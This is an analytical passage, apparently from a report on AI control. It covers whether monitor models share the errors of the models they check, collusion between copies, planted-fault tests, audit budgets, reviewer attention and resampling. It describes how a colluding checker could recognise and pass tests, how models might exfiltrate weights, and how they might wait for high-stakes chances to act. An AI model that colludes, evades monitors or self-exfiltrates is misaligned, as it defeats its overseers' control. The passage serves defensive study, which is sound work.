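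Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases. Independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Many programs drew the circle that passes through three points, when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent system helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65 per cent of same-system pairs failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 55 per cent of pairs from different systems.

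Redundancy still reduced failures. Taking the majority output of every possible group of three programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131 per million cases. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of the individual failures. The worst groups failed on 419 cases, because at least two of their three programs were wrong each time.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared groups of programs from mixed models with groups from a single model. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems, chosen to be neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. Groups of three programs from mixed models achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Single-model groups achieved 27 per cent with three programs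 and 24 per cent with five.

Failures overlapped more on extreme or unusual inputs, where a second opinion would be most valuable. Asking a model to reason step by step, or to try something unconventional, barely changed the overlap. The models were writing programs rather than checking them, but the result gives a developer little reason to expect that giving a copy new instructions will make its failures independent of the worker's.

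### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models also share mistakes of knowledge and judgement. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a set of 349 models, with more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed on more of their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

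Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from three companies on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, versus 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This figure describes the size and direction of forecasting errors, so it can't be used directly in the formula for joint failures. But it makes a correlation of 0.6 look plausible even for models from different companies, and the errors of copies of one model are likely to be more alike.

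The value of a second model also depends on how the developer uses its answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, so they often outvoted those that were right. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, so some other model had the right answer on about five-sixths of the best model's mistakes. A developer could therefore treat any disagreement as an alarm instead of taking a vote, though the weaker models would also disagree with many correct answers.

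A checker usually judges an answer that it is shown instead of producing its own, but it may still approve the mistake it would have made. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this with a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that level:

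similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since strong models resemble strong judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A large Qwen model accepted 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers but 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored ten percentage points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. The researchers also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

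Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks to see how much a checker improves the final answers. They measured improvement as the share of correct answers among those the checker accepted, minus the share that was correct before checking. The improvement was smallest when a model checked itself and largest when it checked a model from another family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. One reason for the small improvement from self-checking may be harmless, which is that recent reasoning models often check their work as they write, so a further check by the same model adds less.

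More worrying evidence comes from medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions about such images, then had them judge their answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71 per cent of their own wrong answers. Each model also judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher if it had written the answer itself, after adjusting for lenient judges and for mistakes that all the models tended to accept. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again helped little, because the model repeated the mistake or gave a compatible answer 79 per cent of the time.

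Jin and colleagues had more success with narrower questions. They identified the visual detail that distinguished the proposed answer from a rival, had the model look for that detail without seeing either answer, and based the verdict on what it found. In one trial, this reversed 23.9 per cent of the wrong acceptances and 12.1 per cent of the right ones. In a control protocol, a developer could similarly ask whether a program sends data to an outside address instead of whether it is harmful.

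Training may also shrink blind spots. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models became much better at judging their own solutions when trained to do so, and that the skill extended to other models' solutions. Such training is easiest when the developer can establish the right answer, which is seldom possible for the advanced work that calls for an untrusted checker. These studies also concern unintentional mistakes, so they cannot show how a checker would respond if a copy of itself deliberately caused harm.

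### Why a checker might stay silent

Collusion requires models to act towards a common end. In August 2026, the news agency AFP reported that a large group of OpenAI agents had acted together to attack another AI company that July (*Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*). Covering for another model differs from joining an attack because a checker has its own instruction to report what it finds.

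Economists have a model of how supervisors come to ignore such instructions. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986) describes an organisation with three levels. The principal at the top, such as a factory owner, cannot see how much effort the agent at the bottom, such as a worker, puts in. The supervisor between them might be an engineer who inspects a sample of the worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty.

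If the owner can see every payment, honest supervision is easy to arrange. The owner pays the engineer a flat wage, so the engineer gains nothing by lying, and pays the worker according to the engineer's report. This fails if the worker can secretly pay the engineer. If a bad report would cost the worker £100, the worker can offer the engineer £50 to leave out the faults, and both will be better off. Tirole concludes that if the owner has no other evidence of quality, the engineer is useless and the owner would not hire one. With some independent evidence, the owner can tie the engineer's pay to the results and recover part of the benefit of supervision.

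Hidden payments are seldom in cash. Tirole cites studies of French organisations, including the state tobacco monopoly, in which foremen usually sided with their workers and gave managers little reliable information. People do face obstacles to such deals. In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort show that the cost of colluding depends partly on the stakes and on how accurate the supervision is.

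Copies of a model may not need a deal to collude. If training had given the model a hidden aim for the world, such as keeping itself in use, every copy would have that aim, so the worker's success would also serve the checker. If each copy instead cared only about its own reward, the checker would gain nothing by staying silent, and a reward for honest reports could set it against the worker. Cotra's suggestion of rewarding copies for exposing one another's lies works best in this second case. Nobody yet knows which kind of aim training would produce.

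This limits which of Tirole's remedies apply to models. A flat wage removes an engineer's financial stake, but models are not paid. Their temptation would come from their aims, which a pay scheme cannot change.

Short relationships are easier to arrange for models than for people. Tirole argues that long relationships help supervisors and workers to collude, which may be one reason organisations hire consultants and move civil servants between posts. A developer can start a new checker for every case, delete its memory afterwards and show it nothing of the worker except the work under review. The two copies then cannot build up favours or threats. They may still cooperate if they already share a goal, because each can predict the other's actions from what it would do itself.

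A model from another developer is a more promising supervisor. It has different weights and a different training history, so any hidden aim it has is less likely to match the worker's. Lu and colleagues found that such a model also tends to be better at catching honest mistakes. But a company may not want to show its most valuable work to a competitor's model. Companies that use similar data and training methods might also produce models with similar aims, just as they produce models with similar errors.

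Tirole also expects organisations to rely on impersonal rules when they cannot trust a supervisor's discretion. Such rules work whatever the model's aims. For instance, software can block certain commands regardless of the checker's score and send a random share of approved actions to human reviewers. But the rules must be simple enough for software to apply, and the developer chose an untrusted checker to make judgements that rules could not capture.

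### When every colleague is the same person

Google DeepMind's safety plan compares untrusted models to human insiders, whom organisations have long had to deal with. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 RUSI commentary by Martin and Mercer, divides the precautions into vetting before the organisation grants access, monitoring afterwards, and foundations such as good governance. In *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), Martin and Mercer note that only a small minority of people pose this risk.

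Because most colleagues are honest, a second signature is a powerful safeguard. If one employee in a thousand is dishonest and a payment needs approval from two employees chosen at random, the chance that both are dishonest is about one in a million. Now suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that training has left a harmful aim in a model's weights. The worker and the checker share those weights, so the chance that both are compromised is still one in a thousand. This is the case where ρ equals 1 in the formula for joint failure.

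Copies can still behave differently because they receive different inputs, and a hidden aim might affect behaviour only in certain situations. The checker may therefore report an action that it would have taken itself in the worker's place. Identical weights also help an investigator, because a developer that catches one copy in deliberate sabotage has reason to suspect them all, whereas an organisation that catches a human spy learns little about the rest of its staff. However, the developer cannot then remove that one copy and keep using the others, which makes the discovery much harder to act on.

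Martin and Mercer acknowledge that many personnel security practices rest on limited evidence. They also point out that several apparent cases of AI deception have explanations that do not involve an intention to deceive. Similarly, a checker may stay silent because it is colluding or because it failed to notice a problem.

### Testing the checker with known answers

A developer can test a monitor in one of the ways airports test baggage screeners. Software adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real luggage, so the supervisor knows what the screener should report and can record whether they do. The developer can likewise mix harmful actions into the work the monitor reviews, while making sure that none of them takes effect.

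These known-answer tests detect a monitor's failure to report a fault, whatever the cause. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish between a supervisor who misreports the result of an inspection and one who takes a payment to stop inspecting. Either would fail to report a planted fault, and so would an honest supervisor with a blind spot. The tests also partly overcome the shortage of expertise, because it is often easier to damage a working program in a known way than to find a fault that someone else has hidden. People can therefore set tests that they could not pass themselves.

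The more tests a checker passes without a miss, the higher the detection rate a developer can infer. A checker with detection rate D passes n independent tests in a row with probability Dⁿ. At a detection rate of 90 per cent, the chance of passing 29 in a row is less than 5 per cent, so a developer who sees 29 passes and no misses can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is above 90 per cent. The same confidence in a rate above 99 per cent takes 299 tests, and for 99.9 per cent it takes almost 3,000.

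That calculation holds only if the checker treats planted cases like real ones. Suppose a colluding checker recognises 90 per cent of the tests and flags them, but mistakes the rest for real actions and lets them through. Its chance of flagging all 29 tests would be less than 5 per cent. If it recognised 99 per cent, it would flag all 29 about three-quarters of the time. Models' growing ability to recognise tests is therefore a serious problem for this method. A developer can make tests more realistic by altering records of real work instead of inventing cases. Realistic tests also deter collusion, because a checker that cannot tell which cases are real risks exposure each time it lets a harmful action through.

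A developer can sometimes distinguish collusion from a blind spot by showing fresh copies of the checker the same harmful action, attributed either to a copy of the checker or to an unrelated model. If the checker consistently approves the action only when it is attributed to a copy, a blind spot cannot explain the difference. The same decision under both labels is less informative, because the checker may recognise its own style or ignore the label. Because people choose which faults to plant, even a perfect score does not show whether the checker would report a kind of harm that nobody had thought of.

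## Human audits on a fixed budget

People have to examine some of the model's real work to find kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant in a test. They also have to judge the cases that monitors flag. Both tasks use the same limited audit budget.

The simplest way to spend the budget is to choose actions at random. Let b be the share of actions that people audit, and d the chance that an auditor who examines a harmful action recognises it. Each harmful act then has a probability bd of discovery and escapes with probability 1 − bd. If a model commits k harmful acts, and each has an independent chance of discovery, all of them escape with probability (1 − bd)ᵏ. Therefore

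chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − bd)ᵏ.

With b at 1 per cent and d at 80 per cent, auditors have a 0.8 per cent chance of catching a single harmful act. If the model commits a hundred, the chance of catching at least one is about 55 per cent. It takes 287 acts to bring the chance to 90 per cent.

### Why audits suit small, repeated harms

At these rates, an average of 124 harmful acts go undetected before auditors catch one. If a model overcharges a customer by $10 each time, the company's customers lose about $1,240 before anyone notices. The company can then search its records for the other cases and repay the money.

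A model that copies its own weights to an outside computer needs to do so only once. Random audits would miss that act 99.2 per cent of the time, and discovering it later might not bring the weights back. To have a 50 per cent chance of catching a single act, people would have to audit 62.5 per cent of everything the model does. Even if they audited everything, they would miss one act in five, because d is 80 per cent.

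Growth also affects the two kinds of harm differently. Suppose the company doubles the work its models do but hires no more auditors, so b falls to 0.5 per cent. If the number of small harmful acts also doubles, the chance of catching at least one stays at about 55 per cent, although twice as many go undetected before the first is caught. The chance of catching a single decisive act halves.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a different kind of audit. It proposes that independent auditors question AI researchers about work that AI did for them, to see whether anyone responsible understands it. If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

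A few dozen audits can therefore reveal a widespread problem, which is what Bodkin and colleagues mainly want to detect. Deliberate sabotage may be much rarer. In the earlier example, where ten of a million daily actions are harmful, auditors with a d of 80 per cent would have to examine about 257,000 actions to have a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one harmful action.

### Random cases and suspicious cases

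People can catch far more harmful actions by auditing those a monitor flags than by auditing at random. The trusted monitor in the earlier example flagged about 10,000 actions a day, including nine of the ten harmful ones. Auditing all of these takes about as much work as auditing a random 1 per cent of the million, but the chance of catching any one harmful action is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, which is 90 times the chance with the random sample.

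Auditing only the actions that raise alarms loses its advantage over random sampling if the model can predict what the monitor tends to miss. The model can then take a harmful action that raises no alarm, and the auditors will never see it. A random sample would still have some chance of including it.

Suppose the company splits its 10,000 audits, using 9,000 for flagged actions and 1,000 for a random selection of the rest. Auditors now catch about 65 per cent of harmful acts of the kind the monitor usually detects, down from 72 per cent. Their chance of catching a given act that the monitor missed is less than one in a thousand, so the random audits offer almost no direct protection against a single decisive act.

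Human audits are mainly useful for measuring how often the monitor misses harmful actions. If one unflagged action in a thousand were harmful, the auditors would probably find an example within three days. Rarer failures take much longer to rule out. After a year of finding nothing, the company could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about ten harmful actions a day were getting past the monitor.

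Bodkin and colleagues also recommend a mix, in which auditors choose most cases by importance or warning signs and select the rest at random, either overall or within each department. The random portion lets auditors follow trends, because a rise in failures among suspicious cases might only mean that auditors had become better at choosing them.

In a simulation of benefit payments, adding ordinary reviews to AI-flagged ones made the results less dependent on how well the AI system flagged errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compared two ways of finding errors in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. Staff either reviewed only the cases that the system flagged or also carried out ordinary reviews, which could find errors in unflagged cases. When the system flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target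 with flags alone and 25 with both methods. When it flagged all of those errors, the numbers were 21 and 27. Payment errors do not adapt to the reviewers, as a capable model might, so the simulation leaves out the strongest reason for auditing such a model at random.

### When misconduct does not pay

Audits might also deter harm. Economists and mathematicians study deterrence with inspection games, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and an inspector decides whether to check. The first player would break the rule if the inspector never checked, but would comply if the inspector always did, making the checks wasted effort.

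*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that the only stable outcome in the standard game is for both players to choose at random, each with a particular probability, so some violations continue. The inspector in that game, like an auditor, may also miss a violation during a check.

The condition for deterrence is easy to derive. Suppose a violation brings a gain G if it escapes and a loss L if the auditor catches it, while compliance brings zero. The expected value of a violation is

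(1 − bd)G − bdL.

This is negative when bd(G + L) is greater than G. Misconduct therefore does not pay if

bd > G / (G + L).

| Size of the gain | Discovery rate needed (bd) | Share to audit if d = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| One-thousandth of the loss | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| One-hundredth of the loss | 1% | 1.2% |
| One-tenth of the loss | 9% | 11% |
| Equal to the loss | 50% | 62.5% |
| Ten times the loss | 91% | Impossible |

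If auditors recognise 80 per cent of the harmful actions they examine, random audits of 1 per cent of actions deter a violation only if the loss from being caught is more than 124 times the gain from going undetected. That ratio may be realistic for a small fraud that would end a career if discovered. If the gain is at least four times the loss, the same auditors cannot deter the violation even by examining every action.

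The timing of the audits matters too. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a game in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods, and the other player can count them. If the inspector can commit in advance to a random schedule, the other player obeys the rules as long as some inspections remain. If a company used up its daily audits by noon, a model that knew this could misbehave all afternoon without risking an audit.

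Software can avoid the problem by giving every action the same independent chance of an audit. With a million actions a day and a 1 per cent chance, the daily number of audits would usually be within 200 of 10,000, so the reviewers' workload would hardly vary. Software can also make the commitment more credible, because nobody has to decide each day whether another audit is worth the effort.

Audits can deter a model only if it cares about some outcome, expects discovery to make that outcome less likely, and has a rough idea of the audit rate. If developers catch a model misbehaving, they can retrain it, narrow its permissions or withdraw it. A model with a lasting aim might count these as losses, but a copy that cared only about finishing its current task might lose nothing if the developer shut it down afterwards.

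Most inspection games with several potential violators treat them as independent. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) studies one inspector and a large number of inspectees who influence one another, which is closer to the situation of a company running many copies of a model. Copies with a shared aim would compare their total gain with their total loss, so one copy might accept certain discovery if that helped the others enough. These games were designed with people, firms and states in mind, and they provide no evidence about how a model would respond.

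The loss, L, also depends on whether the company would act on a discovery. If the company relies on the model too heavily to withdraw it, L may be small even if the written policy is strict. Some harmful acts are mistakes, which no penalty can deter. Auditors can still find them, because the formula for the chance of catching at least one of k acts does not assume a motive.

Audits deter a model least when it has the most to gain. To deter an attempt, the probability of catching it must exceed G/(G + L), where G is the model's gain if it succeeds and L is its loss if it is caught. This threshold approaches 1 as G grows, so auditors would have to catch almost every attempt. Audits, like other penalties, might therefore select for models that wait for high-stakes opportunities.

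An irreversible act is even harder to deter, because the model may keep the gain after discovery. If it does, the expected value of the act is G − bdL, so audits deter it only if bd is greater than G/L. If the gain is as large as the loss, even certain discovery does not deter the act.

Actions that could do irreversible harm have to be checked before they happen. Suppose one action in 10,000 is of this kind. A company whose models take a million actions a day could hold those 100 actions until a person had examined them, which would take just over eight hours at five minutes each. Its chance of catching a decisive act would rise from 0.8 per cent to 80 per cent. This works only if software can identify the irreversible actions and the company accepts the delay.

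### The reviewers' hours

Reviewing 10,000 alarms a day at five minutes each takes about 833 hours, or a full working day for 104 people. The two-stage monitoring described earlier reduced the alarms to about 500, which take about 42 hours, or a working day for five or six people. If reviewers cost $100 an hour, the company would spend about $30 million a year in the first case and $1.5 million in the second.

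With 10,000 alarms, each reviewer would see a genuine one about every 12 working days, after more than a thousand false ones, but with 500, each would see more than one genuine alarm a day.

Five minutes is an assumption, and the right length depends on the purpose of the check. Suppose a reviewer recognises 80 per cent of harmful actions in five minutes but 30 per cent in one. In an hour, they could do 12 five-minute checks or 60 one-minute checks. The shorter checks would find nearly twice as many harmful actions in a random sample, since 60 × 0.3 is 18 and 12 × 0.8 is 9.6. The longer check is clearly better for an action the company is holding because it might be irreversible. Short checks would also miss sabotage that can only be found by reading patiently.

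A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. For every thousand tasks, the first system needs 96 more reviews, which would take eight hours at five minutes each.

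### What happened to code review

Software companies already use a form of human audit. When a programmer proposes a code change, called a pull request, a colleague usually reads it before it becomes part of the product. AI now produces these changes faster, so code review gives some idea of what happens when the work grows faster than the number of reviewers.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of changes per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 changes and the records of 802 developers, and compares each developer's output before and after they began using AI tools. Output per active developer had roughly doubled by April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 per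 cent of changes as AI-authored.

The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

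The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. These figures show that the company met the extra demand mainly with automated review and quick human approvals. They do not directly measure how d changed, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment.

The usual signs of poor quality did not get worse. Developers merged nearly as large a share of changes as before, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. After an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to follow up with a repair than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems. The measures would also miss a carefully hidden fault, because it is designed not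 to cause a visible failure.

Some evidence suggests that people kept reviewing AI-written code carefully. At the same company, AI-authored changes were as likely to receive human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. After the target came in, they also received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to completion, controlling for size. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than changes written by people, although developers merged them faster.

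Bodkin and colleagues examined public AI projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap vanished when the researchers weighted each contributor equally. By June 2026, however, the number of reviewer comments per line of code had fallen to 36 per cent of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46 per cent for others.

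Other open-source data are less encouraging. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes that people had written with AI were closed without any explicit review. The studies cover different projects and count different things, but together they suggest a more consistent decline in the depth of review than in its frequency. Fewer comments might also mean that the code had fewer problems.

Experiments with planted faults show more directly what reviewers notice. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. On different tasks, the agent produced correct code, code with a fault that failed the final checks, or code with a silent fault that passed them. Participants readily recognised the visible failures but often missed the silent faults while feeling highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have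 revealed the problem, and some saw evidence of the fault but misinterpreted it.

A better display may not make auditors more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface showed people what a task required and what the agent had assumed. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. However, controlled studies in this field mostly use artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Professional auditors who knew the system well and expected sabotage might do better.

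### Why people miss rare harms

Even experts find it harder to recognise something they seldom see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for targets on a screen. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when 50 per cent of displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did.

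Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 normal ones into the routine work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1 per cent of the scans showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a session they knew was part of a study, where half the scans showed cancer.

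The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers during routine work and 12 per cent in the later session. Of the 15 cancers missed the first time, all six readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The setting changed along with the share of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain it, because the radiologists believed the routine scans belonged to real patients.

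If auditors of AI work did as well as the radiologists in the later session, they would recognise about eight of the nine harmful actions among the day's 10,000 alarms. At the routine rate, they would recognise about six. Fewer than one alarm in a thousand would involve a harmful action, a much lower rate of genuine cases than in the hospital.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people searching for rare targets become much more reluctant to report one, but show no consistent loss in their ability to tell targets from other things. On the ROC curve described earlier, reviewers raise their threshold and move along the same curve. The size of this shift is uncertain, because smaller studies reported larger effects and the researchers could not obtain data for more than half of the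 eligible comparisons. Few of the studies tested targets rarer than 1 per cent.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. If that is right, shorter shifts and more varied work may help auditors more than instructions to be suspicious.

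People do not always miss more targets when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses, perhaps because its task was fairly easy. When the effect occurs, it is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms.

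Scattering known targets through the work seems more practical. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search 250 displays, 10 per cent of which contained a target. The students found more of these targets, without a noticeable rise in false alarms, when the researchers added 50 displays with a known target and told them afterwards where it was. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often that kind appeared among the added displays.

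A company could use planted cases in this way to keep its human reviewers alert, as well as to test its monitors. To make one alarm in ten harmful, it would have to add about 47 cases to the 500 alarms, which would take four more hours of review a day. With 10,000 alarms, it would need about 1,100 cases and 92 more hours a day. The planted cases would probably help reviewers only with similar kinds of harm.

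Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every search whether they were right worsens the effect of rarity, probably because nearly all the messages confirm that nothing was there. Reviewers might therefore do better with feedback on planted cases but without constant confirmation of routine approvals. Planted cases may also be no better than a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found in an experiment that they did not improve detection beyond what double screening achieved.

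### Reviewers who follow the machine

People may also miss harm because an automated system has marked it as safe, an effect psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

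When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80 to 20 per cent. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from about 82 to 46 per cent, so expertise gives only partial protection. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and a deployed system might make fewer or different mistakes, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary practice.

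Seeing the monitor's score can influence a reviewer's judgement, which matters most in random audits because they are meant to find what the monitor missed. A reviewer who knows that an action received a low score has a reason to approve it quickly. The company can put random and flagged cases in the same queue and hide the score until the reviewer has made a first judgement. Hiding the score withholds useful information, so reviewers may need more time for each case.

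Reviewers may become less able to make that first judgement if they no longer do the work themselves. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that people stay skilled enough to oversee AI by practising the work that AI is taking over. It recommends regular work without AI, much as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot. If a company's budget is fixed, this practice reduces the time its reviewers can spend auditing.

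## Asking the model again before it acts (resampling)

In resampling, a developer asks the model for a second answer and either replaces the first with it or compares the two. A model can produce the second answer in seconds, while reviewers' time is scarce.

The second answer can differ because chance affects what a language model writes. The model builds text a word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely pieces. A different choice early on can lead to a different plan and therefore a different action.

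*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) measured how much a model's actions vary when it repeats a task. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each attempted 200 questions ten times, searching for articles and reading them to find the answers. Depending on the model, ten attempts at the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions. Some variation can remain even at a temperature of zero, where the software should always pick the most likely next token. In a smaller test at that setting, Llama 3.1 averaged 2.3 different sequences in five attempts, though two of the other models never varied.

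### Replacing a suspicious action

Suppose the model proposes a harmful action with probability p in a given situation. A monitor flags harmful actions with probability d and harmless ones with probability f. Software discards any flagged action, draws one new action from the model and carries out the new action without checking it.

Harm can then happen in two ways. The monitor may miss a harmful first draw, which has probability p(1 − d). Or it may flag the first draw, rightly or wrongly, and the replacement may be harmful. The monitor flags the first draw with probability pd + (1 − p)f, and the replacement is harmful with probability p, so

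remaining harm = p(1 − d) + [pd + (1 − p)f]p.

If 1 per cent of the model's proposed actions are harmful, and the monitor flags 50 per cent of harmful actions and 2 per cent of harmless ones, then 0.5 per cent of all proposed actions are harmful and go unflagged. The software replaces the 2.48 per cent of actions that are flagged, and 1 per cent of the replacements are harmful, which adds about 0.02 per cent. Resampling therefore reduces the risk of harm from 1 per cent to about 0.52 per cent. If every proposed action is harmful, resampling does not reduce the risk, because every replacement is harmful too.

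The formula simplifies to

remaining harm = p[1 − (1 − p)(d − f)].

Replacement therefore removes a fraction (1 − p)(d − f) of the harm. The first factor is the chance that a new draw is harmless, and the second is how much more often the monitor flags harmful actions than harmless ones. The table compares replacement with blocking every action the same monitor flags.

| Chance of harm in one draw (p) | Harm left after replacement | Harm left after blocking |
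|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.052% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.52% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 5% |
| 50% | 38% | 25% |
| 90% | 86% | 45% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

Blocking always leaves less harm than replacement, but it also stops 2 per cent of the harmless work. Replacement lets that work continue, so a developer can use a much more sensitive monitor. In the earlier example of a million daily actions, ten of them harmful, one threshold gave a detection rate of 97.5 per cent and 50,000 false alarms. People could not read that many actions, but the model could replace them all. If every action, including each replacement, had the same one-in-100,000 chance of being harmful, the expected number of harmful actions would drop from ten a day to about 0.75.

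The software could also check the new draw and keep drawing until the monitor passed one. In the first example, this only reduces the remaining harm from 0.52 to 0.51 per cent. When p is 100 per cent, it is dangerous because the software keeps drawing until the monitor misses a harmful action. Even a monitor that catches 99 per cent of harmful actions would let one through after an average of 100 draws.

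A limit on the number of draws avoids this. If the monitor flags three draws in a row, the software can stop and pass the case to an auditor. With d at 50 per cent and f at 2 per cent, three flags in a row are about 8,000 times as likely when p is 100 per cent as when it is 1 per cent. That figure assumes the monitor judges each draw independently. If the task really calls for deleting log files, though, every draw may contain a harmless script that looks suspicious.

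### Why the average rate of harm can mislead

The probability p is specific to one situation, but a developer usually knows only the average over many. A model that causes harm in 1 per cent of its actions might have a 1 per cent chance of doing so in every situation, or it might be certain to cause harm in one situation out of a hundred and harmless in the rest. Replacement nearly halves the harm in the first case but does not reduce it in the second.

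The difference shows up in ordinary failures. Mehta cites τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, on which GPT-4o succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts but passed all eight attempts on only 25 per cent of tasks. If its chance of success had been 60 per cent on every task, it would have passed all eight attempts on fewer than 2 per cent of them. The model must have been reliable on some tasks and much worse on others.

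Resampling therefore helps against a model that misbehaves only rarely in a given situation, say at random in one of a hundred draws, but fails against one that misbehaves there consistently. The patient model in Cotra's scenario would be much harder to stop this way, because it might attempt a takeover in nearly every draw once it recognised a good opportunity.

Rare misconduct is harder for investigators to reproduce. If the model always misbehaves in a recorded situation, one replay will show it, but if it misbehaves in 1 per cent of draws, they may have to replay the situation hundreds of times.

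### Repetition in unreliable machines

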